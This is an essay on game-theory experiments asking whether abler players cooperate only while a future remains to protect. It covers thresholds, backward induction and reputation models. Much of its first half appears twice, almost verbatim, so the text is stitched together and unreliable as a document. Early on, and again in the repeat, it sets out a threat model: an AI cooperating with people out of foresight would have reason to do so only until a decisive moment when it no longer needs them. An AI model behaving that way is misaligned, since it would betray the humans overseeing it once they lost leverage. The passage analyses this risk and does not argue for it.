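# Whether smarter players cooperate only while there is a future to protect

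## What does the claim say, and why would a future matter?

Experimental economists study cooperation with small games played for money, in which each player can either help the other at some cost or take advantage of the other. In several of these experiments, people who score higher on reasoning tests cooperate more. In one common test, Raven's matrices, the test-taker finds the missing piece of a visual pattern. "Cognitive ability" here means what such tests measure, and "abler" players are those who score higher.

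Smarter players may cooperate more because intelligence makes people better partners. Or they may notice sooner than others that cooperating benefits them, which it does only while their partner can still return the cooperation or retaliate. If the second explanation is right, smarter players should cooperate no more than others once their partner can no longer respond, and they might even cooperate less.

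The psychologist Steven Pinker popularised the hopeful reading in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), his book on the decline of violence. He starts with a problem that worried the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter: in a prisoner's dilemma played once, defecting seems rational, yet two players who considered their situation as a whole would both see that they should cooperate. Hofstadter imagined a "superrationality" in which each player is certain that the other is rational, and so both cooperate. Pinker asks whether intelligence moves people toward this, and cites an experiment with trainee truck drivers and Garett Jones's comparison of universities, both of which found more cooperation among higher scorers. He concludes that intelligence favours cooperation in the "situation in which its benefits can be foreseen", and that a society that gets smarter may become more cooperative.

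The passage reached the AI debate through LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI risk. Users there discussed whether the world's elite decision-makers can be trusted to handle the arrival of human-level AI without special help. The optimistic argument was that there would be visible warning signs, that elites would respond with safety measures, and that those measures would be enough. The person who presented this argument doubted every step. Pinker's pages, quoted in the same discussion, bear on what to expect of clever people with a great deal at stake, and it is easy to go on to expect the same of a very intelligent machine.

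Pinker's argument, however, relies on two different mechanisms, superrationality and foresight. Superrationality, if it exists, would work even between strangers who meet once, whereas foresight gives players a reason to cooperate only when their choices have later consequences. An AI that cooperated with people out of foresight would have that reason only until the decisive moment, the point from which it could get what it wants whether or not humans cooperate with it. So it matters a lot which mechanism produces the extra cooperation in the laboratory, and the games are simple enough to work out in advance how players would behave under each.

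### The game and its forms

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Behavioral change and cognitive ability in repeated prisoner's dilemma game experiments* (Kawamura, Miura and colleagues, 2021), Japanese adults played for the following points, each worth one yen.

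| A player's points | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 75 | 10 |
| Player defects | 100 | 45 |

Defecting earns a player 25 points more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 35 more if the other player defects. But if both defect, they get 45 points each, when they could have had 75 each by cooperating.

What changes the problem is how often they play. In a one-shot game the two will not meet again. In a finitely repeated game they face each other for a number of rounds that both know in advance. In an indefinitely repeated game chance decides after each round whether another follows, and the continuation probability, written δ, is the chance that it does. (Economists often call such games infinitely repeated, because the mathematics is the same as for an endless game in which players discount later earnings.)

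Kawamura and colleagues set δ using playing cards. After each round, the experimenter drew one of four cards in front of everyone, and a joker ended the game. With one joker among the four, δ was 0.75 and the expected length was 1/(1 − δ) = 4 rounds. With two jokers, δ was 0.5 and the expected length was 2 rounds. Other participants played exactly four rounds or exactly two. The design holds the expected amount of play roughly constant and varies only whether the players know which round is the last, which is the comparison needed to test the foresight explanation.

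### How much future does cooperation need?

Suppose the partner plays grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects for ever. A player who cooperates throughout expects

75 + 75δ + 75δ² + … = 75/(1 − δ).

A player who defects at once takes 100 in the first round and then 45 in every round that follows, which comes to

100 + 45δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when 75/(1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 45δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 75 ≥ 100 − 55δ, so

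δ ≥ (100 − 75)/(100 − 45) = 25/55 = 5/11, or about 0.45.

Defecting gains a player 25 points now but loses 30 points in each later round, so it lowers the player's expected total if enough later rounds are likely. When the chance of another round is at least 5/11, two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Below 5/11, no threat can keep a selfish player cooperating in every round, because grim trigger already carries the harshest punishment available.

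Always defecting remains an equilibrium at every δ, though, because a player who expects the partner to defect does best to defect too, however long the future. The threshold of 5/11 therefore shows when cooperation can benefit a player whose partner is cooperative, but it doesn't predict whether the partner will be.

Risk dominance deals with that doubt. It is a test of whether cooperating is the better bet for a player who thinks the partner equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect. Averaged over the two kinds of partner, grim trigger earns half of 75/(1 − δ) plus half of 10 + 45δ/(1 − δ). Always defecting earns half of 100 + 45δ/(1 − δ) plus half of 45/(1 − δ). The terms in 45δ/(1 − δ) cancel, leaving 30/(1 − δ) ≥ 90, and hence

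δ ≥ 2/3.

The expected totals for the two card games show how different the bets are.

| Player's strategy, against partner's strategy | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger, against grim trigger | 150 | 300 |
| Always defect, against grim trigger | 145 | 235 |
| Grim trigger, against always defect | 55 | 145 |
| Always defect, against always defect | 90 | 180 |

With δ = 0.5, grim trigger gains 5 points if the partner is cooperative and loses 35 if not, so a player must be at least 87.5% sure of the partner. With δ = 0.75, the possible gain is 65 points against the same loss of 35, so 35% confidence is enough. Both games have a cooperative equilibrium, but cooperating with a stranger is a reasonable gamble only in the longer one.

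*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) gives general formulas for both thresholds, with payoffs measured in units of the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection (30 points here). Let g be the extra gain from defecting when the partner cooperates, and ℓ the loss from cooperating when the partner defects. Here g = 25/30 and ℓ = 35/30. Grim trigger is an equilibrium when δ is at least g/(1 + g), and cooperation is risk dominant when δ is at least (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ). The loss ℓ appears only in the second formula because it matters only to a player who doubts that the partner will cooperate.

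Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 papers with 2,415 participants, most of whom played many repeated games in a sitting, and looked at whether their opening moves reflected these thresholds. In their first game, 51% of players cooperated where the payoffs and δ allowed a cooperative equilibrium, and 34% did where they did not. By the seventh game, these rates were 49% and 14%. Also in the seventh game, 56% cooperated where cooperation was risk dominant and 16% where it was not. People do respond to the future, but much of the response is learned, and they mostly learn to stop cooperating where it does not benefit them. Meeting both thresholds does not guarantee cooperation, since in some of the pooled experiments cooperation was risk dominant and most players still defected.

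### Working back from a known last round

Suppose both players know they will play exactly ten rounds. In round ten, no later round exists in which a partner could reward or punish a player's choice, so the round is in effect a one-shot game and both defect. In round nine, each player can work out that the partner will defect in round ten whatever happens now, so cooperating gains nothing and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to round eight and every round before it. Working out the best choice in each round this way, from the last round back to the first, is called backward induction. Each player ends with 450 points, whereas steady cooperation would have earned 750. The result is the same for a thousand rounds as for ten.

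The argument does not apply to a game that may end at random after any round, even if it lasts no longer on average than a game of fixed length. Players never know which round is the last, so they cannot reason backward from it.

Backward induction is valid, but it depends on strong assumptions about what the players know about each other. Each must be selfish and rational, know that the other is, know that the other knows this, and so on; economists call this common knowledge. The number of rounds must also be common knowledge. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a theoretical paper on games whose length is not quite common knowledge, proves that a very small departure from this condition is enough to make cooperation possible again.

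Real players seldom defect from the first round. They often cooperate until near the end. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) found in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that rational, selfish players can behave this way if one has a small doubt about another.

### Why selfish players may cooperate until near the end

The model has two players, Row and Column. Column thinks Row is probably an ordinary selfish player but sees a small chance, q, that Row can only play tit-for-tat, the strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. Row is in fact selfish and knows about Column's doubt.

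If Row ever defects after Column has cooperated, Column knows that Row is selfish, because a tit-for-tat player would never do so. Both players then know that they face a selfish opponent, so by backward induction they defect for the rest of the game. A selfish Row who defects early therefore gets a higher payoff in that round but no more than the mutual-defection payoff in each later round.

Column, meanwhile, can try cooperating until Row first defects. If Row really is a tit-for-tat player, this earns the cooperative payoff in all n remaining rounds. If not, Column gets cheated once. So Column can secure at least qn + b, where b (a negative number) is the payoff for cooperating with a defector, in units that set mutual defection at 0 and mutual cooperation at 1. The point to notice is that this sum grows with n. A selfish Row who imitates tit-for-tat ends up within a fixed distance of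 whatever Column earns, so the value of imitation grows with n as well, while the value of cheating never exceeds the one-time temptation payoff a. With enough rounds left, imitation has to win. Kreps and colleagues show that it does whenever more than

(2a − 4b + 2q)/q

rounds remain.

With the payoffs used above, a is 55/30 and b is −35/30. If Column puts the chance of a tit-for-tat partner at 10%, the formula gives about 85 rounds. In a game of a thousand rounds, a selfish Row would then play tit-for-tat for at least the first 900, and Column would do better to cooperate for nearly all of that time, since every defection brings retaliation. The upper limit on the number of rounds in which anyone defects depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game.

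The ceiling on rounds of defection is higher than necessary. Kreps and colleagues point out that, with payoffs close to these and a partner certain to play tit-for-tat, their formula allows for defection in the last ten rounds, although a player should defect only in the last one.

Even if Column knows that Row is selfish, Row keeps up the imitation as long as Row is not sure that Column knows, and Column profits by seeming to be taken in. In a separate version of the model, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other simply enjoys mutual cooperation. This can also sustain cooperation until the last few rounds, but less securely, because it needs doubt on both sides and the model also has equilibria without lasting cooperation.

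In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model in the laboratory by manipulating what participants believed about their opponents. They judged the model a good predictor of how participants played.

In a game with a known end, a player who understands incentives well may well cooperate more than others in the early rounds, to protect a reputation that is still useful, and then stop more sharply at the end, rather than defect throughout. An average over all ten rounds would hide this difference between early and late play. The last round is the informative one, because there are no later rounds in which a reputation could help.

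### Conditional on what?

People often call tit-for-tat players "conditional cooperators", but the phrase is ambiguous. Cooperation can depend on what the partner has already done or on whether the partner will be able to repay it later. A diner who tips generously for good service in a town she will never visit again is responding only to past conduct. A supplier who treats every customer well, rude or polite, until the final invoice cares only about future business. In the middle of a long repeated game, both kinds of people may make identical moves, and only the final round can distinguish them.

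*Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity* (Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter, 2011) distinguishes two motives for returning cooperation, using terms from the economist Joel Sobel. Intrinsic reciprocity means returning cooperation even when nothing later depends on it. This motive is backward-looking, because a kind act makes the recipient want to be kind in return. Instrumental reciprocity means returning cooperation because doing so earns more later. It is forward-looking, and a perfectly selfish person can practise it. Altruism differs from both because an altruist cares about the other's earnings regardless of how the other has behaved.

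To tell these motives apart, Cabral and colleagues built a game of exchanged favours. In each round the game proposed a random pair of payoffs, which either player could veto. The payoffs always added up to more than zero, but one player's could be negative, and accepting that loss meant doing the other player a favour. For selfish, forward-looking players, the theory gives a maximum loss worth accepting, which rises with δ and is zero when there is no future. The experimenters also kept a running score of each player's past kindness, in which accepting a loss of 60 points counted as 0.60 and refusing it counted as −0.40. In two of the four treatments they told participants when they had reached the last round, so anyone who still accepted a loss could expect no favour in return.

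In an earlier version of their paper, Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter classed 74.2% of their 132 participants as strictly selfish in motive, 19.2% as having some regard for the other's earnings, and only 3.7% as responding to past kindness. I would be cautious about the last figure because, as they note, it depends on how one scores kindness. In the published version (2014), they kept the main conclusion but reported a subtler way in which past kindness affects behaviour.

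## What does the claim say, and why would a future matter?

Experimental economists study cooperation with small games played for money, in which each player can either help the other at some cost or take advantage of the other. In a number of these experiments, people who do well on reasoning tests cooperate more than people who do badly. In one common test, Raven's matrices, the test-taker finds the missing piece of a visual pattern. Here, "cognitive ability" means what reasoning tests measure, and "abler" players are those who score higher.

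The result could mean that intelligence makes people better partners. It could also mean that smarter players notice sooner than others that cooperating benefits them, which it does only while the partner can still return the cooperation or retaliate. If the second explanation is right, smarter players should cooperate no more than others once the partner can no longer respond, and they might even cooperate less.

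The psychologist Steven Pinker popularized the hopeful reading in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), his book on the decline of violence. He starts with a problem that worried the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the seemingly rational move is to defect, yet two players who looked at their situation from outside would both see that they should cooperate. Hofstadter imagined a "superrationality" in which both players cooperate because each is certain that the other is rational. Pinker wonders whether intelligence nudges people in that direction, and cites an experiment with trainee truck drivers and Garett Jones's comparison of universities, both of which found more cooperation among higher scorers. He concludes that intelligence favours cooperation in the "situation in which its benefits can be foreseen", and that a society that gets smarter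 may become more cooperative.

Pinker's passage entered the AI debate when a participant quoted it at length on LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI risk. The discussion was about whether we can trust the world's elite decision-makers to handle the arrival of human-level AI without special help. The hopeful argument was that AI would give visible warning, that elites would respond with safety measures, and that those measures would be enough, though the person who set it out doubted every step. The passage bears on what to expect of clever people with a great deal at stake, and it is easy to go on to expect the same of a very intelligent machine.

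However, Pinker's argument relies on two different mechanisms, superrationality and foresight. Superrationality, if it exists, would work even between strangers who meet once, while foresight gives players a reason to cooperate only when cooperating now affects what happens to them later. An AI that cooperated with people out of foresight would have that reason only until the decisive moment, the point from which it could get what it wants whether or not humans cooperate with it. So it matters a good deal which mechanism produces the extra cooperation in the laboratory.

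### The game and its forms

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Behavioral change and cognitive ability in repeated prisoner's dilemma game experiments* (Kawamura, Miura and colleagues, 2021), Japanese adults played for the following points, each worth one yen.

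| A player's points | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 75 | 10 |
| Player defects | 100 | 45 |

Defecting earns a player 25 points more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 35 more if the other player defects. If both defect for this reason, each gets 45 points, when both could have had 75 by cooperating.

What changes the problem is how often they play. In a one-shot game the two will not meet again. In a finitely repeated game they face each other for a number of rounds that both know in advance. In an indefinitely repeated game chance decides after each round whether another follows, and the continuation probability, written δ, is the chance that it does. (Economists often call such games infinitely repeated, because the mathematics is the same as for an endless game in which players discount later earnings.)

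Kawamura and colleagues used playing cards to set δ. After each round, the experimenter drew one of four cards in front of everyone, and a joker ended the game. With one joker among the four cards, δ was 0.75 and the expected length was 1/(1 − δ) = 4 rounds. With two jokers, δ was 0.5 and the expected length was 2 rounds. Other participants played exactly four rounds or exactly two. The design holds the expected number of rounds constant and varies only whether players know which round will be the last, as a test of the foresight explanation requires.

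### How much future does cooperation need?

Suppose the partner plays grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects for ever. A player who cooperates throughout expects

75 + 75δ + 75δ² + … = 75/(1 − δ).

A player who defects from the start takes 100 in the first round and then 45 in every round that follows, which comes to

100 + 45δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when 75/(1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 45δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 75 ≥ 100 − 55δ, so

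δ ≥ (100 − 75)/(100 − 45) = 25/55 = 5/11, or about 0.45.

A player who defects against grim trigger gains 25 points now but loses 30 in each later round, so defecting lowers the player's expected total once enough later rounds are likely. When the chance of another round is at least 5/11, two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Below 5/11, no threat can keep selfish players cooperating steadily, because grim trigger already uses the harshest punishment available.

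Always defecting is still an equilibrium at every δ, because someone who expects their partner to keep defecting does best to defect too. Once δ reaches 5/11, cooperation can be worthwhile if the partner is cooperative, but a δ that high doesn't guarantee that they will be.

Risk dominance deals with that doubt. It is a test of whether cooperating is the better bet for a player who thinks the partner equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect. Averaged over the two kinds of partner, grim trigger earns half of 75/(1 − δ) plus half of 10 + 45δ/(1 − δ). Always defecting earns half of 100 + 45δ/(1 − δ) plus half of 45/(1 − δ). The terms in 45δ/(1 − δ) cancel, leaving 30/(1 − δ) ≥ 90, and hence

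δ ≥ 2/3.

The expected totals for the two card games show how different the bets are.

| Player's strategy, against partner's strategy | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger, against grim trigger | 150 | 300 |
| Always defect, against grim trigger | 145 | 235 |
| Grim trigger, against always defect | 55 | 145 |
| Always defect, against always defect | 90 | 180 |

Cooperation is an equilibrium both with δ = 0.5 and with δ = 0.75, but cooperating with a stranger is a reasonable gamble only in the longer game, where δ = 0.75. With δ = 0.5, grim trigger gains 5 points if the partner is cooperative and loses 35 if not, so a player needs to be at least 87.5% sure of the partner. With δ = 0.75, the possible gain is 65 points and the possible loss is still 35, so the player needs to be only 35% sure.

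*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) gives formulas for both thresholds that also apply to other payoffs. It measures gains and losses in units of what mutual cooperation adds over mutual defection (30 points here). Let g be the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator and ℓ the loss from cooperating with a defector, so here g = 25/30 and ℓ = 35/30. Grim trigger is an equilibrium when δ is at least g/(1 + g), and cooperation is risk dominant when δ is at least (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ). The loss ℓ appears only in the formula for risk dominance because it matters only to a player who doubts that the partner will cooperate.

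Real players respond to these thresholds, but they learn much of the response by playing. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 papers with 2,415 participants, who played several repeated games in a sitting, and looked at opening moves. In their first game, 51% of participants cooperated where the payoffs and δ allowed a cooperative equilibrium, and 34% where they did not. By the seventh game, the figures were 49% and 14%, so players mostly learned to stop cooperating where no cooperative equilibrium existed. In that game, 56% cooperated where cooperation was risk dominant and 16% where it was not. Neither threshold guarantees cooperation. In some of the pooled experiments, a large share of players defected even though cooperation was risk dominant.

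### Working back from a known last round

Now suppose both players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In round ten, no later round exists in which a partner could reward or punish anything, so the round is in effect a one-shot game and both defect. In round nine, both players can foresee that the partner will defect in round ten whatever they do now. They gain nothing by cooperating, so they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to round eight and every earlier round. This method of working out the best choice in the last round and then moving back one round at a time is called backward induction. Each player ends up with 450 points instead of the 750 that steady cooperation would have brought. Players would also defect in every round if they knew the game would last exactly a thousand rounds.

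The argument doesn't apply to a game that ends at random, even if the game lasts no longer on average than one of fixed length. The reasoning has to start from a known last round, and players in such a game never know that the current round is the last.

Backward induction is valid, but it depends on strong assumptions about what the players know about each other. Each must be selfish and rational, know that the other is, know that the other knows, and so on without end; economists call this common knowledge. The number of rounds must also be common knowledge. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a theoretical paper, proves that a very small departure from this last condition is enough to make cooperation possible again.

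In experiments, players rarely defect in every round. They often cooperate for a while and stop near the end. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) found in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that selfish, rational players can produce this pattern if at least one player has a small doubt about the other.

### Why selfish players may cooperate until near the end

Their model has two players, Row and Column. Column thinks Row is probably an ordinary selfish player but sees a small chance, q, that Row can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move. Row is actually selfish and knows about Column's doubt.

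If Row ever defects after Column has cooperated, Column learns that Row is selfish, because a tit-for-tat player would never do so. Both players then know that they face a selfish opponent, so by backward induction they defect for the rest of the game. A selfish Row who defects early therefore gets a high payoff for one round and no more than the mutual-defection payoff in each round after that.

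Column, meanwhile, can try cooperating until Row first defects. If Row really is a tit-for-tat player, this earns the cooperative payoff in all n remaining rounds. If not, Row cheats Column once and the damage stops there. So Column can secure at least qn + b, where b (a negative number) is the payoff for cooperating with a defector, in units that set mutual defection at 0 and mutual cooperation at 1. This sum grows with n. A selfish Row who imitates tit-for-tat ends up within a fixed distance of whatever Column earns, so the value of imitation grows with n as well, while cheating never brings more than the one-time temptation payoff, a. With enough rounds left, imitation has to win. Kreps and colleagues show that it does whenever more than

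(2a − 4b + 2q)/q

rounds remain.

With the payoffs used above, a is 55/30 and b is −35/30. If Column puts the chance of a tit-for-tat partner at 10%, the formula gives about 85 rounds. In a game of a thousand rounds, a selfish Row would then play tit-for-tat for at least the first 900. Column has good reason to cooperate, since each defection brings retaliation, and in any equilibrium that leaves no mutual gain unused, neither player defects in those rounds. The number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game.

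The ceiling is cautious. Kreps and colleagues point out that, with slightly milder payoffs and a partner certain to play tit-for-tat, their formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, though it should actually occur only in the final round.

Cooperation can last even if Column knows that Row is selfish. As long as Row is not sure that Column knows, Row keeps up the imitation and Column benefits from pretending to be fooled. In another version of the model, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other enjoys mutual cooperation. This can also sustain cooperation until the last few rounds, but less securely, because it needs doubt on both sides and the model also has equilibria without lasting cooperation.

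In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model in the laboratory by manipulating participants' beliefs about their opponents. They judged that the model predicted the participants' behaviour well.

In a game with a known end, a player who understands incentives well may well cooperate more than others in the early rounds, while a good reputation is still useful, and then stop more abruptly at the end. We therefore shouldn't expect such a player to defect throughout. An average over all ten rounds would combine the early cooperation with the late defection and obscure both. The last round is the informative one, because there are no later rounds for a reputation to affect.

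### Conditional on what?

People often call tit-for-tat players "conditional cooperators", which can mean that their cooperation depends on how the partner has behaved, or that it depends on whether the partner will have a chance to repay it. A diner who tips generously for good service in a town she will never visit again is responding only to past conduct, while a supplier who treats even rude customers well until the final invoice is considering only future business. In the middle of a long repeated game, both kinds of people may make the same moves, so only the last round can distinguish them.

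*Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity* (Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter, 2011) takes the two terms in its title from the economist Joel Sobel. Intrinsic reciprocity means returning cooperation even when nothing later depends on it, because a kind act makes the recipient want to be kind in return. Instrumental reciprocity means returning cooperation because doing so earns more later, so even a perfectly selfish person can practise it. Altruism differs from both because an altruist cares about the other player's earnings regardless of how that player has behaved.

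To tell these motives apart, Cabral and colleagues built a game of exchanged favours. Each round offered the two players a randomly drawn pair of payoffs, which either could veto. The payoffs always summed to more than zero, but sometimes one was negative, and a player who accepted a loss did the other a favour. In theory, selfish, forward-looking players should accept losses only up to a limit, which rises with δ and is zero when there is no future. The experimenters also kept a running score of each player's past kindness, in which accepting a loss of 60 points counted as 0.60 and refusing it counted as −0.40. In two of the four treatments, they told participants when the last round had come, so anyone who still accepted a loss could not expect the favour to be returned.

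In an earlier version of their paper, Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter classed 74.2% of their 132 participants as strictly selfish in motive, 19.2% as having some regard for the other's earnings, and only 3.7% as taking kindness into account. The last figure depends on how one scores kindness, so it deserves less weight than the first. The published version (2014) kept the main conclusion but reported a subtler way in which past kindness affects behaviour.

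Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, used a more direct test. Participants in an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma chose one move to apply if the round was the last and another to apply if it was not, so each person's choices with and without a future could be compared. Cooperation was higher when the game might continue. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette's account of the results, few participants returned cooperation in a final round even when they knew that their partner was cooperating in it.

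However, cooperating only when a future remains does not prove that a player has reasoned it through. In *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error*, Reuben and Suetens designed repeated games in which returning cooperation only when a future remained was a mistake for anyone trying to maximise earnings, whatever they believed about their partner. It was still one of the most common cooperative strategies. Some people seem to follow the rule of thumb "be good to those you will meet again" whether or not it raises their earnings.

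### Three explanations and their predictions

If smarter players do cooperate more in repeated games, they might do so because they understand the incentives better, make fewer mistakes, or have kinder motives. These explanations can all be partly true, but they imply different changes in cooperation as players expect fewer future rounds.

Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), reviewing earlier theory in *Facing the Grim Truth*, note that kindness works by lowering the threshold. If a player values each of her partner's points at a fifth of one of her own, mutual cooperation is worth 90 to her, defecting on a cooperator 102 and mutual defection 54, so the δ she needs falls from 5/11 to 12/48, or one quarter. If she values the partner's points at more than about 0.38 of her own, she prefers to cooperate with a cooperator even in a one-shot game. Kindness should therefore make the most difference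 where the future is too short to keep selfish players cooperating, and little where they cooperate anyway. Dal Bó and Fréchette report a consistent finding by Anna Dreber and colleagues. People who gave more money away in a dictator game, where one player divides a sum and the other has no say, cooperated more in repeated games only when cooperation could not be an equilibrium.

Mistakes matter most in long games. A player who means to cooperate but defects through inattention can set off several rounds of retaliation, so a group that makes fewer mistakes should gain an advantage as play goes on. In a single-round game, a mistake can't set off retaliation, and if defecting is the best move, mistakes only add a little unintended cooperation.

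Players who understand the incentives better should cooperate more than others when δ is high. In games without a future, defection is the best move for everyone, so this gap should close if all players recognize that. Kawamura and colleagues reasoned along these lines about their games with a known end, where they expected neither more able nor less able players to respond to the number of rounds. If less able players don't recognize that defection is best, however, they may go on cooperating while more able players defect, which would make the gap negative.

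Duffy and colleagues have a simple model that makes this precise. A player comes to the game with a default, d, a feeling from life outside the laboratory about how far cooperation pays. Thinking about the game then yields a signal, s, equal to the true advantage of cooperating plus some noise. The player's estimate is a weighted average of the two:

estimate = λs + (1 − λ)d, with λ = σₚ²/(σₚ² + σᵢ²).

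Here σᵢ² is the noise in the player's own reasoning, which the model takes to be smaller for abler players, and σₚ² is the uncertainty around the default. The player cooperates if the estimate is above zero. Suppose that cooperating really earns 25 points less than defecting, as it does against a cooperator in a one-shot game, and that two players share a default of +20. The abler player, with λ = 0.9, has an average estimate of −20.5 and usually defects. The less able player, with λ = 0.3, has an average estimate of +6.5 and usually cooperates out of habit. Without any habit, the two groups' cooperation rates cross exactly where the future becomes long enough for cooperating to earn more than defecting. Abler players cooperate more than less able players when the future is longer than that, and less when it is shorter. A habit of cooperating moves the crossing towards longer futures.

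The "social heuristic hypothesis" is an account of how such a habit might arise. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* describes it as the idea that self-interested people who profit from cooperation in repeated dealings develop cooperative intuitions. These intuitions save effort but can lead people to cooperate against their own interest in a one-shot game. The hypothesis belongs to a wider family of theories that contrast quick, inflexible intuition with slow, flexible deliberation. *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* starts from the same contrast. If abler people deliberate more, or better, they should be quicker to notice when the usual reasons for cooperating are missing.

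It is less clear whether people bring a cooperative default into the laboratory. Duffy and colleagues had 100 students play 24 games against a computer. The students knew it was a computer playing grim trigger, so kindness towards the opponent can have played little part. They opened with cooperation in 11.5 games on average, although the best policy called for it in only 8. The excess could reflect a habit of cooperating, but random errors could also produce it, because there were 16 games in which to cooperate by mistake and only 8 in which to defect by mistake.

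Understanding incentives better and making fewer mistakes can each produce a small negative gap in a one-shot game, so the sign of the gap alone can't distinguish them, but where the gap arises may. Better understanding should make opening moves shift with δ, while fewer mistakes should make cooperation last longer once it has begun. If abler players had more of what Hofstadter calls superrationality, they would cooperate more in one-shot games even without any kindness.

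| Explanation | Long uncertain future (δ well above 2/3) | Short uncertain future (δ below 5/11) | Known last round | One-shot game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp of incentives | Abler players cooperate more, from the opening move | No gap, or abler players cooperate less | No gap, or abler players cooperate less, perhaps after cooperating more in earlier rounds | No gap, or abler players cooperate less |
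| Fewer mistakes | Abler players cooperate more, with a gap that widens over the rounds | Little or no gap | Little or no gap | Little or no gap |
| Kinder motives | Abler players cooperate slightly more | Abler players cooperate more | Abler players cooperate more, above all with partners who have cooperated | Abler players cooperate more |

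## Do abler players cooperate more when play may continue?

The first broad evidence that abler people cooperate more in repeated games came from comparing universities. In *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (2008), which Pinker cites, the economist Garett Jones gathered 36 prisoner's dilemma experiments run with students between 1959 and 2003. He compared the cooperation rate in each with the university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average.

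Jones compared averages for whole universities, so the correlation he found could appear even if ability made no difference to an individual's choices. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, point out that students at those universities differed in many other ways that might have produced it. In repeated games, how much a player cooperates also depends on the partner. If a few able students keep cooperation going, the people they play with will cooperate more too, whatever their own scores. A university's average therefore can't separate the effect of a player's own ability from the effect of having able partners.

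### Ability in pairs

*Average player traits as predictors of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel, 2014) reports an experiment in which 167 students at George Mason University played ten rounds of the game with one partner and later took a Raven test of reasoning ability. Both partners knew the number of rounds, but after each of the first nine they could still respond to each other's choices. In each round, both players earned $1 if they both cooperated and $0.25 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned $1.50 and the other earned nothing.

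A student's own test score barely predicted how often that student cooperated. Scoring one standard deviation higher was associated with 2.6 percentage points more cooperation, an estimate about as large as its standard error. The pair's average score was a better predictor. When both partners scored one standard deviation higher, they both cooperated in about 32% of rounds, compared with an average of 22%.

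Both results can be true because joint cooperation depends on how well two players' choices match. Students in this experiment cooperated in 40% of rounds on average. Two such players would both cooperate in 16% of rounds if they chose independently, and in 40% if their choices always matched. So an able pair can achieve more joint cooperation than other pairs even if its members each cooperate little more often than other students.

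The difference seems to arise in round two. Ability did not predict who cooperated in round one, but among students whose first round ended in mutual cooperation, the abler ones were more likely to cooperate again in the next. This mattered because cooperation tended to last once both players had begun it. Estimates of ability's effect on this second choice range from 11 to 28 points per standard deviation, and the larger ones rest on only about 25 choices, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. With only 83 pairs, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect of individual ability.

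Older studies are similarly mixed. As Al-Ubaydli and colleagues recount, Terhune (1974) found a correlation of only 0.1 between a pair's average test score and its joint cooperation over 150 rounds, which could easily be due to chance. Segal and Hershberger (1999) found a correlation of 0.31 among twins who knew they were playing 100 rounds against each other. Hirsh and Peterson (2009) found no significant link between individuals' ability and their cooperation in a ten-round game.

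### Groups sorted by test score

One way to test whether ability works through pairs and groups is to put able people together. Proto and colleagues did this with students, mostly at the University of Warwick. On the first day the students took a Raven test of 30 puzzles. The experimenters ranked them by score and, two days later, called the upper half to one session and the lower half to another. They did not tell the students how they had sorted them, and of about 100 asked afterwards, only one or two guessed that it involved intelligence. The two halves were similar in personality. "Less able" here means only that a student scored in the lower half of a group of university students.

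Everyone then played a long series of indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner from the same session. In each round, players got 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. The temptation to defect on a cooperator is therefore small, because the defector gains only 2 points now and could lose 23 in every later round if the partner stops cooperating.

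The games with δ = 0.75 involved 66 abler and 64 less able students. The two groups cooperated at similar rates in the first five games. After that, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% in the abler groups, while it stayed at about 40% in the less able groups. Individual sessions showed similar patterns.

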